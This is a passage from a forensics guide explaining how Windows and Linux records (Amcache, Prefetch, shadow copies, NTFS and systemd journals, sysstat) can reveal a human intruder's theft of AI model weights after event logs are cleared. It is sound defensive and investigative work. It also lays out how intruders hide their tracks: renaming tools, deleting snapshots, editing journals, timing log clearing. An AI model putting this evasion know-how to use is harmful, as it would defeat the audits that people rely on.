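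Later work has mostly kept this account. In *Comparative Analysis of Amcache Trace Formation Mechanisms* (2023), Tokarev and Tokareva installed, ran and removed the same software on Windows 10 and Windows 11 and compared the traces after each step. In *AmCache-EvilHunter* (2026), Souza, Chavarro and Batista cite that comparison to support the claim that Amcache can preserve information about deleted and renamed files. They still divide the entries into roughly the same three groups.

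In Lagny's tests on later versions of Windows 10, the scheduled task rewrote a separate list of installed applications each time it ran, dropping programs that had been removed. That finding may need revision. *Forensic journey* (2025), published on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, reports real cases in which an entry for the remote-access program AnyDesk remained after the program was removed. Both accounts could be right if investigators reached those machines before the task next ran. Amcache stores the time of the task's last run, so an examiner can check this explanation. Microsoft may also have changed the behaviour since 2019.

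Since Windows 11 version 22H2, the Program Compatibility Assistant has also kept a text file that pairs each program's path with the time it last ran, according to Sygnia's *Diving into the new windows 11 PCA artifact*. But Securelist's *The king is dead, long live the king!* found that in version 24H2 this file covers only programs started through File Explorer. Programs started from the command line leave no entry, whether or not they have a graphical interface. A fault in handling some program names can also stop the file from getting new entries, so a list that ends early isn't proof of tampering.

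### Why practitioners disagree

Microsoft's incident responders say that Amcache cannot prove that a program ran, but Lagny concluded from tests that some entries can. The two views differ less than they seem to, because the entries are no longer labeled by kind and an examiner has to work out which ones prove execution.

Investigators can sometimes infer that a program ran by ruling out other reasons for its Amcache entry. Securelist gives the example of an employee who denies running anything suspicious, although Amcache has an entry for the file-transfer program WinSCP in the employee's Downloads folder. Downloads was not among the folders that Lagny saw the scheduled task scan. If WinSCP also doesn't match any installed application, the remaining explanation is that it ran. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because Microsoft could have added folders to the scan without announcing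 it. The same entry for a program on the desktop, which the task did scan, would show only that the file was there.

Securelist's article is inconsistent about whether an entry shows that a program ran. According to the text, only programs that needed a shim can reliably be considered executed, but the summary table treats presence in the main list as a sign that a program probably ran.

Sources disagree on whether a single value in a Shimcache entry can show that a program ran. In versions from Vista to 8.1, Windows set a flag in the entry when it started the program, so examiners could separate programs that had run from those that someone had only seen in a folder. Parisi noted that the flag's real name and purpose were unknown. Windows 10 dropped the flag, but the developer of a widely used Shimcache reader later began to treat the last four bytes of each entry as a replacement. According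 to the documentation for *Windows.Registry.AppCompatCache* in the forensic tool Velociraptor, a value of 1 "indicates execution". Ray considers execution highly likely in that case but would never rely on the value alone, and Microsoft rules out Shimcache as proof of execution on Windows 10 and later.

The cautious view is better for a formal finding, because the meaning of those bytes appears to have been inferred from observation and an update could change it. A mistake matters less when a response team is deciding which of 500 computers to examine first, so the team can reasonably use the value as a lead.

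### Diagnostic telemetry files

Windows also collects diagnostic data for Microsoft, in files that can corroborate these caches. Han and colleagues found roughly three months of program history in them and about a year of other data, including installations and removals. An entry for the compression program 7-Zip included its version, its folder and the time of installation. This could matter in a data theft, because intruders often compress files before sending them. If an intruder installs such a program and removes it the same night, the diagnostic data may still contain both events.

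The program history also gives some idea of how long a program was in use. In one example, Windows summarised about 124 seconds of Chrome activity, with the browser's window in front for about 12 seconds. A series of summaries can show that a program was running at particular times, although Han and colleagues found exact start and end times hard to establish. Windows doesn't collect the data continuously, so it can miss a program that runs only briefly. A transfer of more than two hours is more likely to appear, if the machine's telemetry level includes program history.

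### A renamed program, run once and deleted

Suppose an intruder controls a Windows 11 workstation that can reach the weights. They download WinSCP as a single file to a shared folder, rename it update.exe and double-click it at 22:00. It finishes sending the terabyte at about 00:13. The intruder then deletes update.exe and clears the event logs.

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave out |
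|---|---|---|
| Prefetch | update.exe ran once, at about 22:00 | That it was WinSCP, and when it stopped |
| Amcache | The path of update.exe, its size, its hash and its original name | Possibly everything, if Windows made no entry |
| Shimcache | The old and new names, with the same modification time | When it ran, and everything until the next shutdown |
| Program Compatibility Assistant | The path, and a start at about 22:00 | What the program did |
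| Diagnostic telemetry | update.exe was running that evening | Exact start and end times |

Deleting the program does not delete these entries, because Windows stores them in separate files. Renaming the program does not change the information the developer built into it, so Amcache may still list WinSCP as the original name. However, an intruder can alter that information before running the program, and Microsoft warns examiners not to trust it blindly.

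The hash is harder to fake, but Windows calculates it from only the first 31,457,280 bytes (30 MiB) of a file. Securelist tested this with two forensic tools, one smaller than the limit and one larger. For the larger tool, Amcache recorded the correct full size but a hash of only the first part. Searching a database for that hash would find nothing, because databases hold hashes of whole files. An examiner who suspects a particular program can instead download a known copy, hash its first 31,457,280 bytes and compare the results.

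Shimcache would contain both names only if Windows had added the file before it was renamed, for example because the intruder looked at it in File Explorer. If both entries are there, they independently support what Amcache shows about the program's identity. Prefetch shows when the program ran. Together, the records could show much more convincingly than any one of them alone that somebody ran a disguised copy of WinSCP at about 22:00.

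These caches still would not show that a terabyte left the machine. Windows creates them to decide what to load and whether a program needs a shim, and neither decision requires measuring what the program sends. A Prefetch file for a two-hour transfer looks the same as one for a program that somebody opened and immediately closed. The telemetry summaries describe how long a window was in use, but a slow upload of much less data could take just as long. Investigators have to get the volume from another record, such as SRUM's byte counts for update.exe.

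The evidence would be much weaker if the same theft took place on a Windows server, where Prefetch is normally off and SRUM has no network counts. Amcache and Shimcache might show that the program had been on the server, but the examiner would need other records to show that it ran and how much data it sent.

### Programs that come with Windows

In the example, the examiner could treat update.exe as suspicious because it didn't belong on the machine. An intruder who uses copying tools built into Windows removes that clue. *Evidence of Execution* recommends looking in Prefetch for programs including xcopy, which copies files and folders, and bitsadmin, which manages file transfers. Both can be present on a machine that nobody has attacked, so the examiner needs evidence that they ran, because their presence alone isn't suspicious.

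Amcache may not contain such a tool. Lagny found that cmd.exe, the standard Windows command line, was missing from it because the program did not need a shim. On the Windows 8.1 test machine, a separate compatibility report recorded 12 launches of cmd.exe and the times of the first and last, but Microsoft dropped that report in Windows 10.

Prefetch can still show that a built-in tool ran, and a tool that has run only once or twice deserves attention. If xcopy has a run count of 1 and ran on the night of the theft, that is a strong lead. But if an administrator's script runs xcopy every hour, the eight stored run times cover only the last eight hours, so by the next morning the time of the intruder's run is gone and the run is only counted in the total. The list of loaded files might include a script or folder that points to the intruder, as it did with CMSTP. Otherwise the examiner has to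 look outside the cache. Windows updates the Prefetch file at each run, and the file system's change journal may still contain records of those updates after the run times are gone.

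## Shadow copies, file-system journals and recovered logs

Older versions of these caches and of the event logs can survive in a *shadow copy*, a snapshot of a disk volume (a section of storage that Windows treats as one drive, such as C:). Backup programs need snapshots because files can change during copying. If Windows took a snapshot before an intruder cleared the logs, an investigator may be able to open it and read the earlier logs. Even without a snapshot, the disk may still contain fragments of the old log, and the file system's records may show that somebody created and deleted a large archive.

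### How a shadow copy works

Taking a snapshot is quick because Windows doesn't copy the whole volume. It freezes all writes to the disk for at most ten seconds while it sets up the snapshot, according to Microsoft's *Volume Shadow Copy Service (VSS)*. After that, before a program overwrites part of the disk, Windows saves the old content in a reserved storage area. It saves this content in 16 KB blocks, as Internet Initiative Japan's *VSS Does Not Protect User Data* explains. To show the volume as it was, Windows combines the saved blocks with the unchanged blocks on the live disk.

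Suppose the Security event log fills three blocks and half of a fourth when Windows takes a snapshot at noon on Monday. That night an intruder sends out a terabyte of weights between 22:00 and 00:13, then clears the log at 01:00 on Tuesday.

| Time | What happens to the log | What Windows saves |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:05 | A new event goes into block 4 | Block 4 as it was at noon |
| Monday 22:00 | Events from the theft go into block 4 | Nothing, because it already has the noon version |
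| Tuesday 01:00 | The intruder clears the log, and a new one overwrites block 1 | Block 1 as it was at noon |

An investigator who opens Monday's snapshot gets blocks 1 and 4 from the storage area and blocks 2 and 3 from the live disk, which together form the complete log up to noon on Monday. The next 13 hours, including the theft, are missing because the snapshot contains block 4 as it was before those events. The older entries may still show how the intruder got in, for example through a sign-in the previous week.

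A snapshot contains log entries about the theft only if Windows took it after the theft and before the intruder cleared the log. If Windows takes a snapshot every 24 hours and the intruder clears the log three hours after starting to copy the data, the chance that a snapshot falls in between is 3 in 24, or about 13%. If the intruder waits a full day, a snapshot will almost certainly contain the evidence.

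Investigators can check for tampering by comparing the log on the live disk with the copy in the snapshot. The documentation for *vshadow 0.1.2*, a free tool from We Investigate Anything, recommends comparing file sizes, since a cleared log is much smaller than its snapshot copy. According to lecture notes on samsclass.info, clearing the Security log records event 1102 in the new log. The notes also warn that an intruder may replace the log with an older version, which would lack this entry, and advise checking the file's file-system timestamps.

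### Which machines have shadow copies

Desktop editions of Windows create snapshots for two recovery features. One is System Restore, which creates them before events such as updates or when a user asks for one. Many machines have none because the setting that creates them is off by default, according to Microsoft's *System Protection*.

It is also unclear how long System Restore's snapshots last. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 24H2 system restore points now expire after 60 days* (2025) reported a limit that Microsoft had confirmed, but a comparison Microsoft published a year later gives none. On the Windows Latest writer's machines, some snapshots expired after 10 days and others lasted up to 90.

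The comparison comes from *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available* (Vargas, 2026). The second feature, point-in-time restore, takes a snapshot every 24 hours by default, keeps it for up to 72 hours and uses up to 2% of the disk. It is on by default on home computers and unmanaged business computers. According to Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows*, Windows 11 version 26H2 also turns it on for managed computers if the Windows volume is at least 200 GB.

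That version began to reach users on 29 September 2026, according to Giret (2026) in *Microsoft Starts Rolling Out Windows 11 Version 26H2*. However, Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) lists three features that the update turns on for commercial organisations, and this one is not among them, so an investigator should check the setting on each machine. Because of the 72-hour limit, someone who first examines the machine a week after the theft will find no snapshot from that night.

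Snapshots can disappear sooner if space runs out. Windows normally deletes the oldest first, but according to the guide *Change Restore Point Retention for Point-in-time Restore in Windows 11*, it deletes all of them if it can't save a block in time, for example because the disk is full. An intruder who packs a terabyte of weights into an archive on the Windows drive could fill the disk and unintentionally destroy the snapshots. The space limit also makes a snapshot unlikely to preserve the archive itself. On a 2 TB drive, a 2% limit is 40 GB, which is plenty for event logs but only a twenty-fifth of the archive.

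Once an administrator turns the feature on, Windows Server can take regular snapshots of volumes with shared folders so that users can recover their own files. Redmond Channel Partner's *Freeze Frame* (2004) gives a default schedule of twice a day from Monday to Friday, and repeats Microsoft's advice to allow about 10% of the volume's size. Microsoft's default maximum is 64 snapshots per volume, which at ten a week would go back a little over six weeks if space allows. But servers often keep shared folders on a different volume from Windows, and then these snapshots won't contain the event logs.

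Some snapshots also leave out users' files. Internet Initiative Japan saved ten PDF files on a desktop, took a snapshot, deleted the files and tried to recover them. It recovered all ten intact on Windows 7, but on Windows 10 every recovered file had parts replaced by zeros. The cause was a setting called ScopeSnapshots, which has limited snapshots of the C: drive to Windows' own files since Windows 8. Recovery worked normally on Windows Server 2012 and 2016.

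The tests did not include event logs. Windows stores these in a system folder, so snapshots probably include them, but an examiner should confirm this on a machine with the same version. Vargas states that point-in-time restore includes local user files, which should make snapshots on current desktops more useful than those in the 2017 tests.

### Rebuilding a deleted shadow copy

An administrator can delete shadow copies with a single command, and ransomware routinely does so. *Reconstruct the World From Vanished Shadow* (Kobayashi and Suzuki, 2018) showed that much of a deleted shadow copy can remain on the disk. Windows keeps a catalogue that lists the shadow copies and their dates, and a *store* for each one that contains its saved blocks. When Kobayashi and Suzuki deleted all the shadow copies on a volume, Windows overwrote almost the whole catalogue but left the stores nearly intact.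 Within minutes it also removed the file-system entries for the stores, so most forensic tools could no longer find them.

Investigators often recover deleted files by *carving*, or searching the raw disk for patterns that mark a known file type. Ordinary carving works badly on a shadow copy store because each saved block is only 16 KB and most files are larger. The rest of a file may be elsewhere in the store, in another snapshot's store or on the live disk.

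Kobayashi and Suzuki therefore wrote a tool that rebuilds the whole snapshot. It searches the disk for the five structures that describe a store, which always appeared in the same order in their tests, and uses the structures' positions to make a new catalogue. Other software can then use this catalogue to combine the saved blocks with the live disk.

The original dates of the snapshots are lost. Windows needs to apply the stores in the right order, so the tool assumes that newer stores are further along the disk and gives them made-up dates an hour apart. Windows sometimes puts a new store nearer the start of the disk, so the examiner may have to correct the order by hand. The made-up dates are useless as evidence, but the events in a recovered log have their own times.

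To test the tool, Kobayashi and Suzuki put ten files of each of three sizes (3 KB, 5 MB and 15 MB) on a disk, took a snapshot and changed every file slightly. They then tried to recover the original versions in three situations:

- straight after deleting the snapshots
- after deleting the snapshots and the files, then copying ten 5 MB files to the disk and deleting them, five times over
- after running the ransomware Teslacrypt

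Their tool recovered every file in all three tests. Of the four other products they tried, only an older version of one commercial program recovered anything, and only in the first test.

These results are strong, but the second test wrote only 250 MB of new data to the disk. A workstation in normal use can write far more than that in a day, and recovery depends on whether both the store and the unchanged blocks on the live disk survive. On a Windows 7 disk that had been in use for a month, the tool recovered the three snapshots that Windows still listed and one that had been deleted. This test is closer to a real case, but it doesn't show how many other snapshots could not be recovered.

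Later software has made surviving snapshots easier to read but has done less to help recover deleted ones. The vshadow tool reads snapshots from disk images made on any version from Windows Vista to Windows 11, but its documentation doesn't describe a way to rebuild a deleted catalogue. Kobayashi and Suzuki's tool was last changed in January 2023, according to a 2024 listing on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. An examiner should test it on a current version of Windows before using it there.

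### Why solid-state drives make recovery harder

A conventional hard disk leaves deleted data in place until new data overwrites it. A solid-state drive (SSD) must erase its memory cells before it can reuse them, so Windows sends it the TRIM command to identify blocks that no longer belong to any file. The drive can then erase them in the background. *Check, Enable or Disable TRIM Support for SSD Drives in Windows 11* confirms that Windows uses TRIM by default on volumes with NTFS, its usual file system.

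In *SSD Forensic*, Hadi, Khan and Harris (2023) measured how quickly deleted files are lost on SSDs. They put 115 files, in four batches, on each of three SSDs connected to a Windows 7 laptop, deleted them, and copied the drives after one minute, one hour and twelve hours. On two of the drives, no files were intact after one minute. On the third, 46 files were still intact after twelve hours, but none of the five files larger than 5 GB was.

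The drives were old 64 GB models, and current ones may behave differently. The experiment also tested ordinary files, not shadow copies, but Windows keeps each store in a file and deletes that file along with the snapshot, so TRIM should affect it too. Until someone repeats Kobayashi and Suzuki's tests on a current SSD, an investigator should treat recovering a deleted snapshot from one as possible but unlikely.

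Investigators can't always stop the loss by unplugging the machine. Hadi and colleagues recount an experiment in which an SSD began erasing data as soon as it had power again and finished within minutes. This happened even when the drive was connected through a write blocker, a device that prevents the examiner's computer from changing the disk. An examiner could remove the memory chips and read them directly, but Hadi and colleagues note that this doesn't work if the drive is encrypted. An examiner who has the key can still decrypt any deleted data that the drive returns in the normal way.

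### Fragments of event logs on disk and in memory

The events missing from Monday's snapshot may still be on the disk. In the example, the last version of block 4 contained the events from Monday afternoon and night. Clearing the log made that block available for other files, but the events remain until Windows overwrites the block or an SSD erases it.

Carving could recover a lot of log data from older versions of Windows. *Automated Windows event log forensics* (Murphey, 2007) explains that Windows XP and Server 2003 cleared a log by deleting the file and starting a new one, often elsewhere on the disk. The old log stayed intact in unallocated space, the part of the disk that no current file uses.

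Murphey describes a fictional but typical case in which someone has reformatted a 60 GB drive and reinstalled Windows. Carving finds 100 old logs, but the Windows event viewer can open only two. Many of the others have a header with out-of-date positions for the first and last events. Windows also wrote the current positions after the latest event, and Murphey's program copies them into the header, which repairs another 50 logs. After a check for other errors, 46 logs remain, with 69,000 events from the 18 months before the reformatting.

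Recovery is harder with EVTX, the format Windows has used for event logs since Vista. It saves space by storing only one copy of the wording that similar events share. According to the GitHub page for the recovery tool *EVTXtract*, the full text of a record therefore often depends on other records nearby. A fragment might contain a time, an account name and a network address without the text that explains what happened. In *A Novel File Carving Algorithm for EVTX Logs*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2018) designed a method that first reassembles logs from their pieces, then extracts single records from those too damaged to rebuild. They found that it still performed well on fragmented and corrupted logs.

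The computer's memory may also contain fragments of event logs, because Windows handles events there before writing them to disk. Andrea Fortuna's *Using Volatility and EVTXtract* (2017) describes how to extract logs in both the old and new formats from a copy of memory. An investigator normally has to make that copy before anyone turns the machine off. If it is already off, the hibernation file may help. Portland State University's *Windows Forensic Investigations* notes that this file contains part of the memory from the last shutdown, even if the user has never hibernated the computer.

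### How the file system records a deleted archive

An intruder who compresses files before sending them may delete the archive afterwards. NTFS indexes every file in its *master file table*, where each entry contains the file's name, size, timestamps and location on the disk. When someone deletes a file, Windows marks its entry as free but doesn't erase the entry until a new file reuses it. The entry may still show that an archive of about a terabyte existed, even if nothing remains of the archive.

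The SSD experiment provides some evidence for this. After twelve hours, Hadi and colleagues could still list 329 of the 345 deleted files across the three drives, nearly all with their original sizes, although the content of most was corrupt. The laptop was otherwise idle, and Windows would reuse the entries sooner on a busy machine.

Very small files fit inside the table entry itself, so if an intruder used a script of a few hundred bytes to pack and send the weights, an examiner may be able to recover the whole script.

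NTFS also keeps a *change journal*, which lets backup and search programs find out what has changed without scanning the whole disk. Each record contains a time, the file's name, its number in the master file table and the kind of change. If an intruder packed the weights before sending them, the journal might contain these records:

| Time | File name | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 20:05 | model.7z | Created |
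| Monday 21:28 | model.7z | Closed after writing |
| Monday 21:40 | model.7z, then holiday.bak | Renamed |
| Tuesday 00:20 | holiday.bak | Deleted |

The file's number is the same in all four records, so the examiner can follow the archive even though it was renamed. Windows reuses these numbers, but each record also includes a count that goes up with each reuse, so the examiner can tell the archive from a later file with the same number.

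The journal does not record the file's size, but its timestamps give a rough upper limit. This archive took 83 minutes to write, long enough for a terabyte at 200 MB per second. A much smaller file could take as long on a slow or busy machine, so the size in the master file table is far better evidence if it survives. But if the journal had shown the file created and closed within ten seconds, the examiner could rule out a terabyte on any ordinary drive.

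The USN journal has a maximum size, and Windows discards the oldest records to make room for new ones. Examiners can carve for discarded records because Microsoft has published their structure. Velociraptor's *Carving $USN journal entries* (2021) describes carving as a last resort that is less effective on SSDs.

NTFS keeps a separate transaction log to repair itself after a crash, and this log can supply more detail about very recent changes. In *Windows Instant Messaging App Forensics* (2016), researchers downloaded files through the Facebook app and then examined the log. It recorded the full path and creation time (11:49:27) of a .zip file in the Downloads folder, and showed that Windows had created and deleted a temporary copy two seconds later.

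Snapshots can extend these records further back, because each contains the master file table as it was when the snapshot was taken. SANS's *Introduction to Shadow Timelines* shows how to list the files in each snapshot, including those already deleted, and merge the lists into one timeline. A snapshot taken at 23:00 on Monday should list holiday.bak and its size. It should do so even where ScopeSnapshots leaves out users' files, since the ten corrupted PDFs in Internet Initiative Japan's test still had their names.

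An intruder with administrator rights can delete the change journal or alter a file's timestamps. The journal may record when the timestamps were altered, because altering them changes the file. As with SRUM, a journal whose records begin on the night of the theft needs an explanation.

The more serious limitation is that reading a file does not create a journal record. If the intruder sends the weights directly from their original location, they don't need to create, rename or delete an archive, so the file system may contain no sign of the theft.

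### Snapshots and backups outside the host

An intruder who can clear the event logs can usually delete the shadow copies on the same disk, so copies made by other systems are safer. A *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, can save a snapshot of a virtual machine's disk, and often its memory, in files that the virtual machine can't reach. An administrator inside the virtual machine therefore can't change or delete the snapshot, but the hypervisor's administrator can. Investigators can also take a snapshot to preserve a suspect machine before normal use overwrites more evidence.

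Large organisations often keep their data on *storage arrays*, separate devices that provide disk space to many servers. Microsoft explains that an array can take snapshots itself, either by saving only the changes or by making a complete copy. A complete copy is better for an investigator because it can be read even if an intruder wipes the live disk.

A snapshot on an array may still be under the host's control, however. Windows Server includes a tool that can manage both hardware and Windows snapshots. If the array accepts such commands from the host, an intruder who controls the host may be able to delete its snapshots. The investigator should ask the storage administrator what permissions the host had on the array.

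Cloud services can keep copies for longer than a desktop does. Windows 365, which gives employees a Windows computer that runs in Microsoft's cloud, keeps restore points for up to a month, according to Vargas. These are in cloud storage, and the restore feature is always on.

| Where the copy is | Who can normally delete it |
|---|---|
| The host's own disk | The host's administrator |
| A hypervisor | The hypervisor's administrator |
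| A storage array | The storage administrator, and possibly the host's |
| A backup server | The backup administrator, and any host with permission to delete its own backups |

As with a central log server, this separation fails once the intruder obtains the other administrators' credentials. Some backup systems therefore lock each backup for a fixed period, during which even the backup administrators cannot delete it.

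Like a shadow copy, a backup contains only what was in the log when the backup was made. A nightly backup that reads the event log at 23:00 on Monday should include the intruder's sign-in, if Windows logged it, but nothing from the remaining 73 minutes of the transfer. When the intruder clears the log two hours later, the copy on the backup server doesn't change.

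## Traces on Linux servers after logs are cleared

Most of the host records described so far exist only on Windows, but the weights of a large AI model are more likely to be on a Linux server. Linux is the most popular server operating system, as Gardner notes in *Investigating server compromises with cgroups*, and AI developers train and run most large models on it. An investigator who examines one of their machines will usually find nothing like SRUM.

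Common versions of Linux don't save a history of the bytes each program sends unless an administrator sets this up. systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, can count bytes for each service, but this is off by default (Linux Audit, *IPAccounting setting*). The monitoring program atop shows network use per process only with an extra module (Debian, *ATOP(1)*). Tools such as nethogs show it live but can't show past traffic, and they aren't always installed (Tecmint, *4 Tools to Find Which Linux Process Is Using Your Bandwidth*). Investigators therefore have to combine several narrower records.

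Linux distributions keep different records because each packages the kernel (the core of the operating system) with its own tools and settings. Common distributions include Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Root, the administrator account, can alter nearly all of these records. Many are in /var/log alongside the ordinary logs, so an intruder who deletes the whole folder destroys far more than one who clears only the best-known files.

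### Logins

Linux has traditionally recorded logins in several files. The utmp file lists current users, wtmp keeps a history of logins and logouts, btmp lists failed attempts, and lastlog holds each account's latest login. The SSH server, which handles remote logins, also sends a message to the system log. An intruder who edits one of these records may forget another. If lastlog shows a login at 21:52 on Monday that is missing from wtmp, somebody may have removed the wtmp entry. The examiner should first rule out an innocent cause, since not every program writes to all of these files.

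According to *utmp(5)*, a login entry holds the user name, the terminal, the remote computer's name and address, and the time. A logout entry in wtmp has the same terminal but an empty user name, so if someone deletes only the login, the examiner finds a logout with no matching login. Every entry is the same length, 384 bytes on common 64-bit servers, so a file whose size isn't a multiple of 384 has been damaged or carelessly edited.

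The wtmp file also records restarts and, when someone changes the clock with the standard command, the old and new times. The programs that write to wtmp don't create it, so if an intruder deletes the file, recording stops until something else recreates it.

Debian 13 ("trixie"), released in 2025, changed much of this. Debian's *Issues to be aware of for trixie* explains that Debian dropped the commands that read the old files because those files can't store times after 2038. Administrators can choose to install replacements. In Debian's *Re: utmp in trixie* (2025), a mailing-list discussion before the release, Michael Stone objected that systemd's replacement for utmp did not match it exactly, and proposed running both to find the gaps.

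Missing login files are weaker evidence of tampering on Debian 13, because Debian itself tells administrators that they can delete the old btmp and lastlog files after upgrading. It also recommends deleting wtmp if they don't install its replacement, wtmpdb. Even with wtmpdb, remote logins may be missing if the administrator has installed a different SSH server. Debian explains that its own SSH server writes to the new database directly, so the component that records other logins skips SSH to avoid duplicates.

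### The systemd journal

systemd stores messages from the kernel, services and other programs in a binary log, the *journal*. An intruder who clears logs is likely to clear this one, and on some machines it exists only in memory and disappears at every restart. But removing part of it tends to leave signs.

Each message has some fields that the program supplies and others that the systemd journal adds. *systemd.journal-fields(7)* lists the added ones, which include the user, the program's path, its full command line and the service it belongs to. The program can't change these. If malware sends a message that looks like one from the SSH server, the journal still adds the malware's path. A command line can also contain the name of a weights file or the address of a remote server. Root can still edit the journal file afterwards.

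systemd's *Journal File Format* describes several features that make such editing difficult to hide. Each entry has a sequence number, the clock time, the time since the machine started, and a code that identifies that start. If entry 48,391 directly follows entry 48,210, then 180 entries are missing. The examiner has to collect all the journal files before drawing this conclusion, because the system journal and the users' own journals share one series of numbers. Missing entries at the beginning are normal, since systemd deletes old files to save space. If someone sets the clock back, the clock times jump but the time since the start keeps increasing.

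The systemd journal stores each distinct value, such as a user ID or a program's path, only once. Each entry points to the values it uses, and each value has a count of the entries that point to it. If 57 entries point to one user ID and an intruder removes one of them without correcting the count, an examiner would find a count of 57 but only 56 entries. When systemd detects damage, it is supposed to leave the file alone and start a new one, so a clumsy edit may lead systemd to preserve the altered file.

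A careful editor could correct the counts and recalculate the checksums, because neither requires a secret. *Forward Secure Sealing*, an optional feature, adds a secret. The administrator creates two keys, leaves the sealing key on the server and stores the verification key elsewhere. At regular intervals, 15 minutes by default, systemd calculates a code from the new entries and the current sealing key, and adds the code to the journal as a seal:

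seal for interval t = HMAC-SHA-256(key for interval t, entries since the previous seal)

key for interval t + 1 = one-way function of the key for interval t

systemd then erases the old key. Anyone who takes the current key can calculate later keys but can't work back to earlier ones, while the holder of the verification key can check every seal. A comment in docs.rs' *qjournal 0.2.0*, a separate implementation of the method, sums up the aim as detecting tampering "without the ability to forge past entries".

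If the log is sealed every quarter-hour, on the quarter-hour, and the intruder signs in at 21:52 and becomes root at 21:55, any changes to entries up to 21:45 can be detected. The intruder can alter the record of the 21:52 login undetected, because its interval was still open when they gained access to the key. For the same reason, valid seals on later entries are weak evidence unless the examiner can show that the intruder didn't take the key. Sealing is most useful for the days before the theft, when the intruder may have been exploring the network from an ordinary account.

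Sealing also can't prevent deletion. If the intruder deletes the whole journal, nothing is left to check, although its absence is obvious. The seals don't cover fields that systemd has to keep updating, such as the links between entries. An altered link might hide an entry that is still in the file, so an examiner should read the file from beginning to end as well as use the normal viewer.

### Bytes sent since the server started

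The kernel counts the bytes that each network interface has sent since the server last started. Clearing the logs doesn't reset these counters, so an investigator can still read them a week after a data theft if nobody has restarted the server.

Suppose the server has been running for 40 days and normally sends 5 GB a day, so the investigator would expect a total of about 200 GB. If the counter shows 1.23 TB, about 1.03 TB is unexplained, which fits 1 TB of weights plus the usual network overhead. The counter doesn't show when the data left or where it went.

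This comparison fails on an interface that normally carries terabytes a day. But servers in a training cluster often exchange data through separate network cards, and the card connected to the internet may carry much less traffic. The examiner should therefore compare each interface's traffic with its own usual level.

### Saved performance histories

Two optional packages, sysstat and atop, save these counts at intervals so that administrators can investigate past slow periods. The sar command reads sysstat's history. According to *sar(1)*, the saved data can include the kibibytes (units of 1,024 bytes) sent per second on each interface and read per second from each disk, as well as network file system activity.

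Whether a server has this history depends largely on its distribution:

| System | Is sysstat collecting data by default? |
|---|---|
| Ubuntu 24.04, new installation | Yes, where the image includes sysstat |
| Ubuntu 24.04, upgraded from an earlier release | Not necessarily |
| Debian 13 | No, even after someone installs the package |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | No, because an administrator has to install it |

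The Ubuntu entries come from Basak's *sysstat service is not enabled by default*, which reports a fault that made new and upgraded machines behave differently. For Debian, the source is Luberda's *sysstat for Debian* (2004), a note that still accompanies the package. Red Hat says that sysstat, once running, collects data every ten minutes and keeps 28 days of history. Its *How to change the collection interval of the SAR data in RHEL8* gives the same interval for versions 8 to 10.

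sysstat can keep data for slightly longer than 28 days. It normally names each file after the day of the month, so the file for 7 December replaces the one for 7 November. The disk therefore holds between 28 and 31 files at a time (Godard, 2023, *sysstat(5)*). An investigator who wants data from a month ago should copy it before the file for the same day this month replaces it.

Missing samples can also be a sign of tampering. A full day has 144 samples at ten-minute intervals. On Basak's test machine, each sample added about 6.4 KiB to the file, or roughly 923 KiB a day. File size varies with the number of disks and other devices, but files from ordinary days on the same server should be about the same size. A much smaller file could mean that someone removed samples or that the server was off.

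atop also saves a sample every ten minutes and deletes files after 28 days in Debian's default setup. It records more than sysstat, including the running processes and how much each one read from disk, but administrators usually have to install it.

### The one-terabyte example in ten-minute averages

Suppose the copy begins at 22:04 on Monday and runs at a steady 1 Gb/s. If the server sends little else, sysstat's history should look like this:

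| Time of sample | Average speed since the last sample | Data sent since the last sample |
|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | 75 MB/s | 45 GB |
| 22:20 to 00:10 (12 samples) | 125 MB/s | 75 GB each |
| 00:20 | about 92 MB/s | 55 GB |

The total is 1,000 GB. The first ten-minute average is 60% of the full speed, so the copy ran for six of those minutes and began at about 22:04. The same calculation gives an end time of about 00:17. If the speed varies, these times are more precise than SRUM's hourly rows allow, because each sar sample covers only ten minutes. sar displays 125 MB/s as about 122,070 because it reports kibibytes per second.

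At 10 Gb/s the copy would affect only two or three samples, but the interface's traffic would stand out at over a gigabyte per second. At 100 Mb/s it would add 12.5 MB/s to about 133 samples. Normal traffic could hide that, so the examiner would need to compare those hours with the same hours on several other days.

The history doesn't record the program, user or destination, but atop, if run as root, can help identify the program. If one process read about 75 GB from disk in each interval when the interface sent 75 GB, that process was probably sending the file. This is an inference from two separate measurements, but without atop's network module, the server is unlikely to have anything closer to a SRUM row.

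The match can fail even if the process did send the weights, because Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory. A server with enough memory may still hold the weights from when it loaded the model, so the process can send them with almost no disk reads.

These histories are harder to alter consistently because the data is copied. Once a day, sysstat writes a text report from its binary file. Red Hat's older setup does this at 23:53, so Monday's report would already show the first 795 GB leaving. Godard describes a newer default that writes the report just after midnight. If the intruder edits only the binary file at 01:00, it will no longer match the report.

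atop has another useful property. It restarts at midnight, and the first sample in each new file gives totals since the server started. Suppose the intruder deletes Tuesday's file, which contains the end of the transfer. The examiner can subtract the interface's total at the start of Monday's file from the total at the start of Wednesday's. The difference still includes the whole terabyte, though not its timing. This works only if the server hasn't restarted in between.

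If an intruder deletes every sysstat and atop file, the kernel's running total is the only one of these records left on the server. Other measurements survive only if the organisation also sends them to a central monitoring server.

### Bytes per service

systemd's own byte counts can tie traffic to a service. An administrator turns on the IPAccounting setting for one service or for all of them, and the kernel then counts the bytes and packets that its processes send and receive. *IP Accounting and Access Lists with systemd* (2017) demonstrates this with a service that sent small test packets for about ten minutes. When the service stopped, systemd logged 50,880 bytes and 605 packets in each direction. At the test's stated size of 84 bytes, 605 packets would come to 50,820 bytes, so the count was very close.

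That log line can appear after an intruder has cleared the journal. Suppose the intruder breaks into a web service, uses it to send the terabyte of weights on Monday night, and clears the journal at 01:00. The service keeps running until Thursday, when an administrator restarts it and systemd writes the service's total, including that terabyte, to the new journal. An investigator who arrives before the restart can read the running count directly.

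The traffic total that systemd keeps for a service doesn't show where or when the data was sent, and it may not include the stolen data at all. systemd counts traffic only after someone turns counting on. If the intruder signs in over SSH and starts a copying program, the traffic belongs to that user's session and isn't included in the web service's total. systemd can also open a network connection on behalf of a service, and it counts that traffic separately. Traffic from programs that build their own raw network packets isn't counted.

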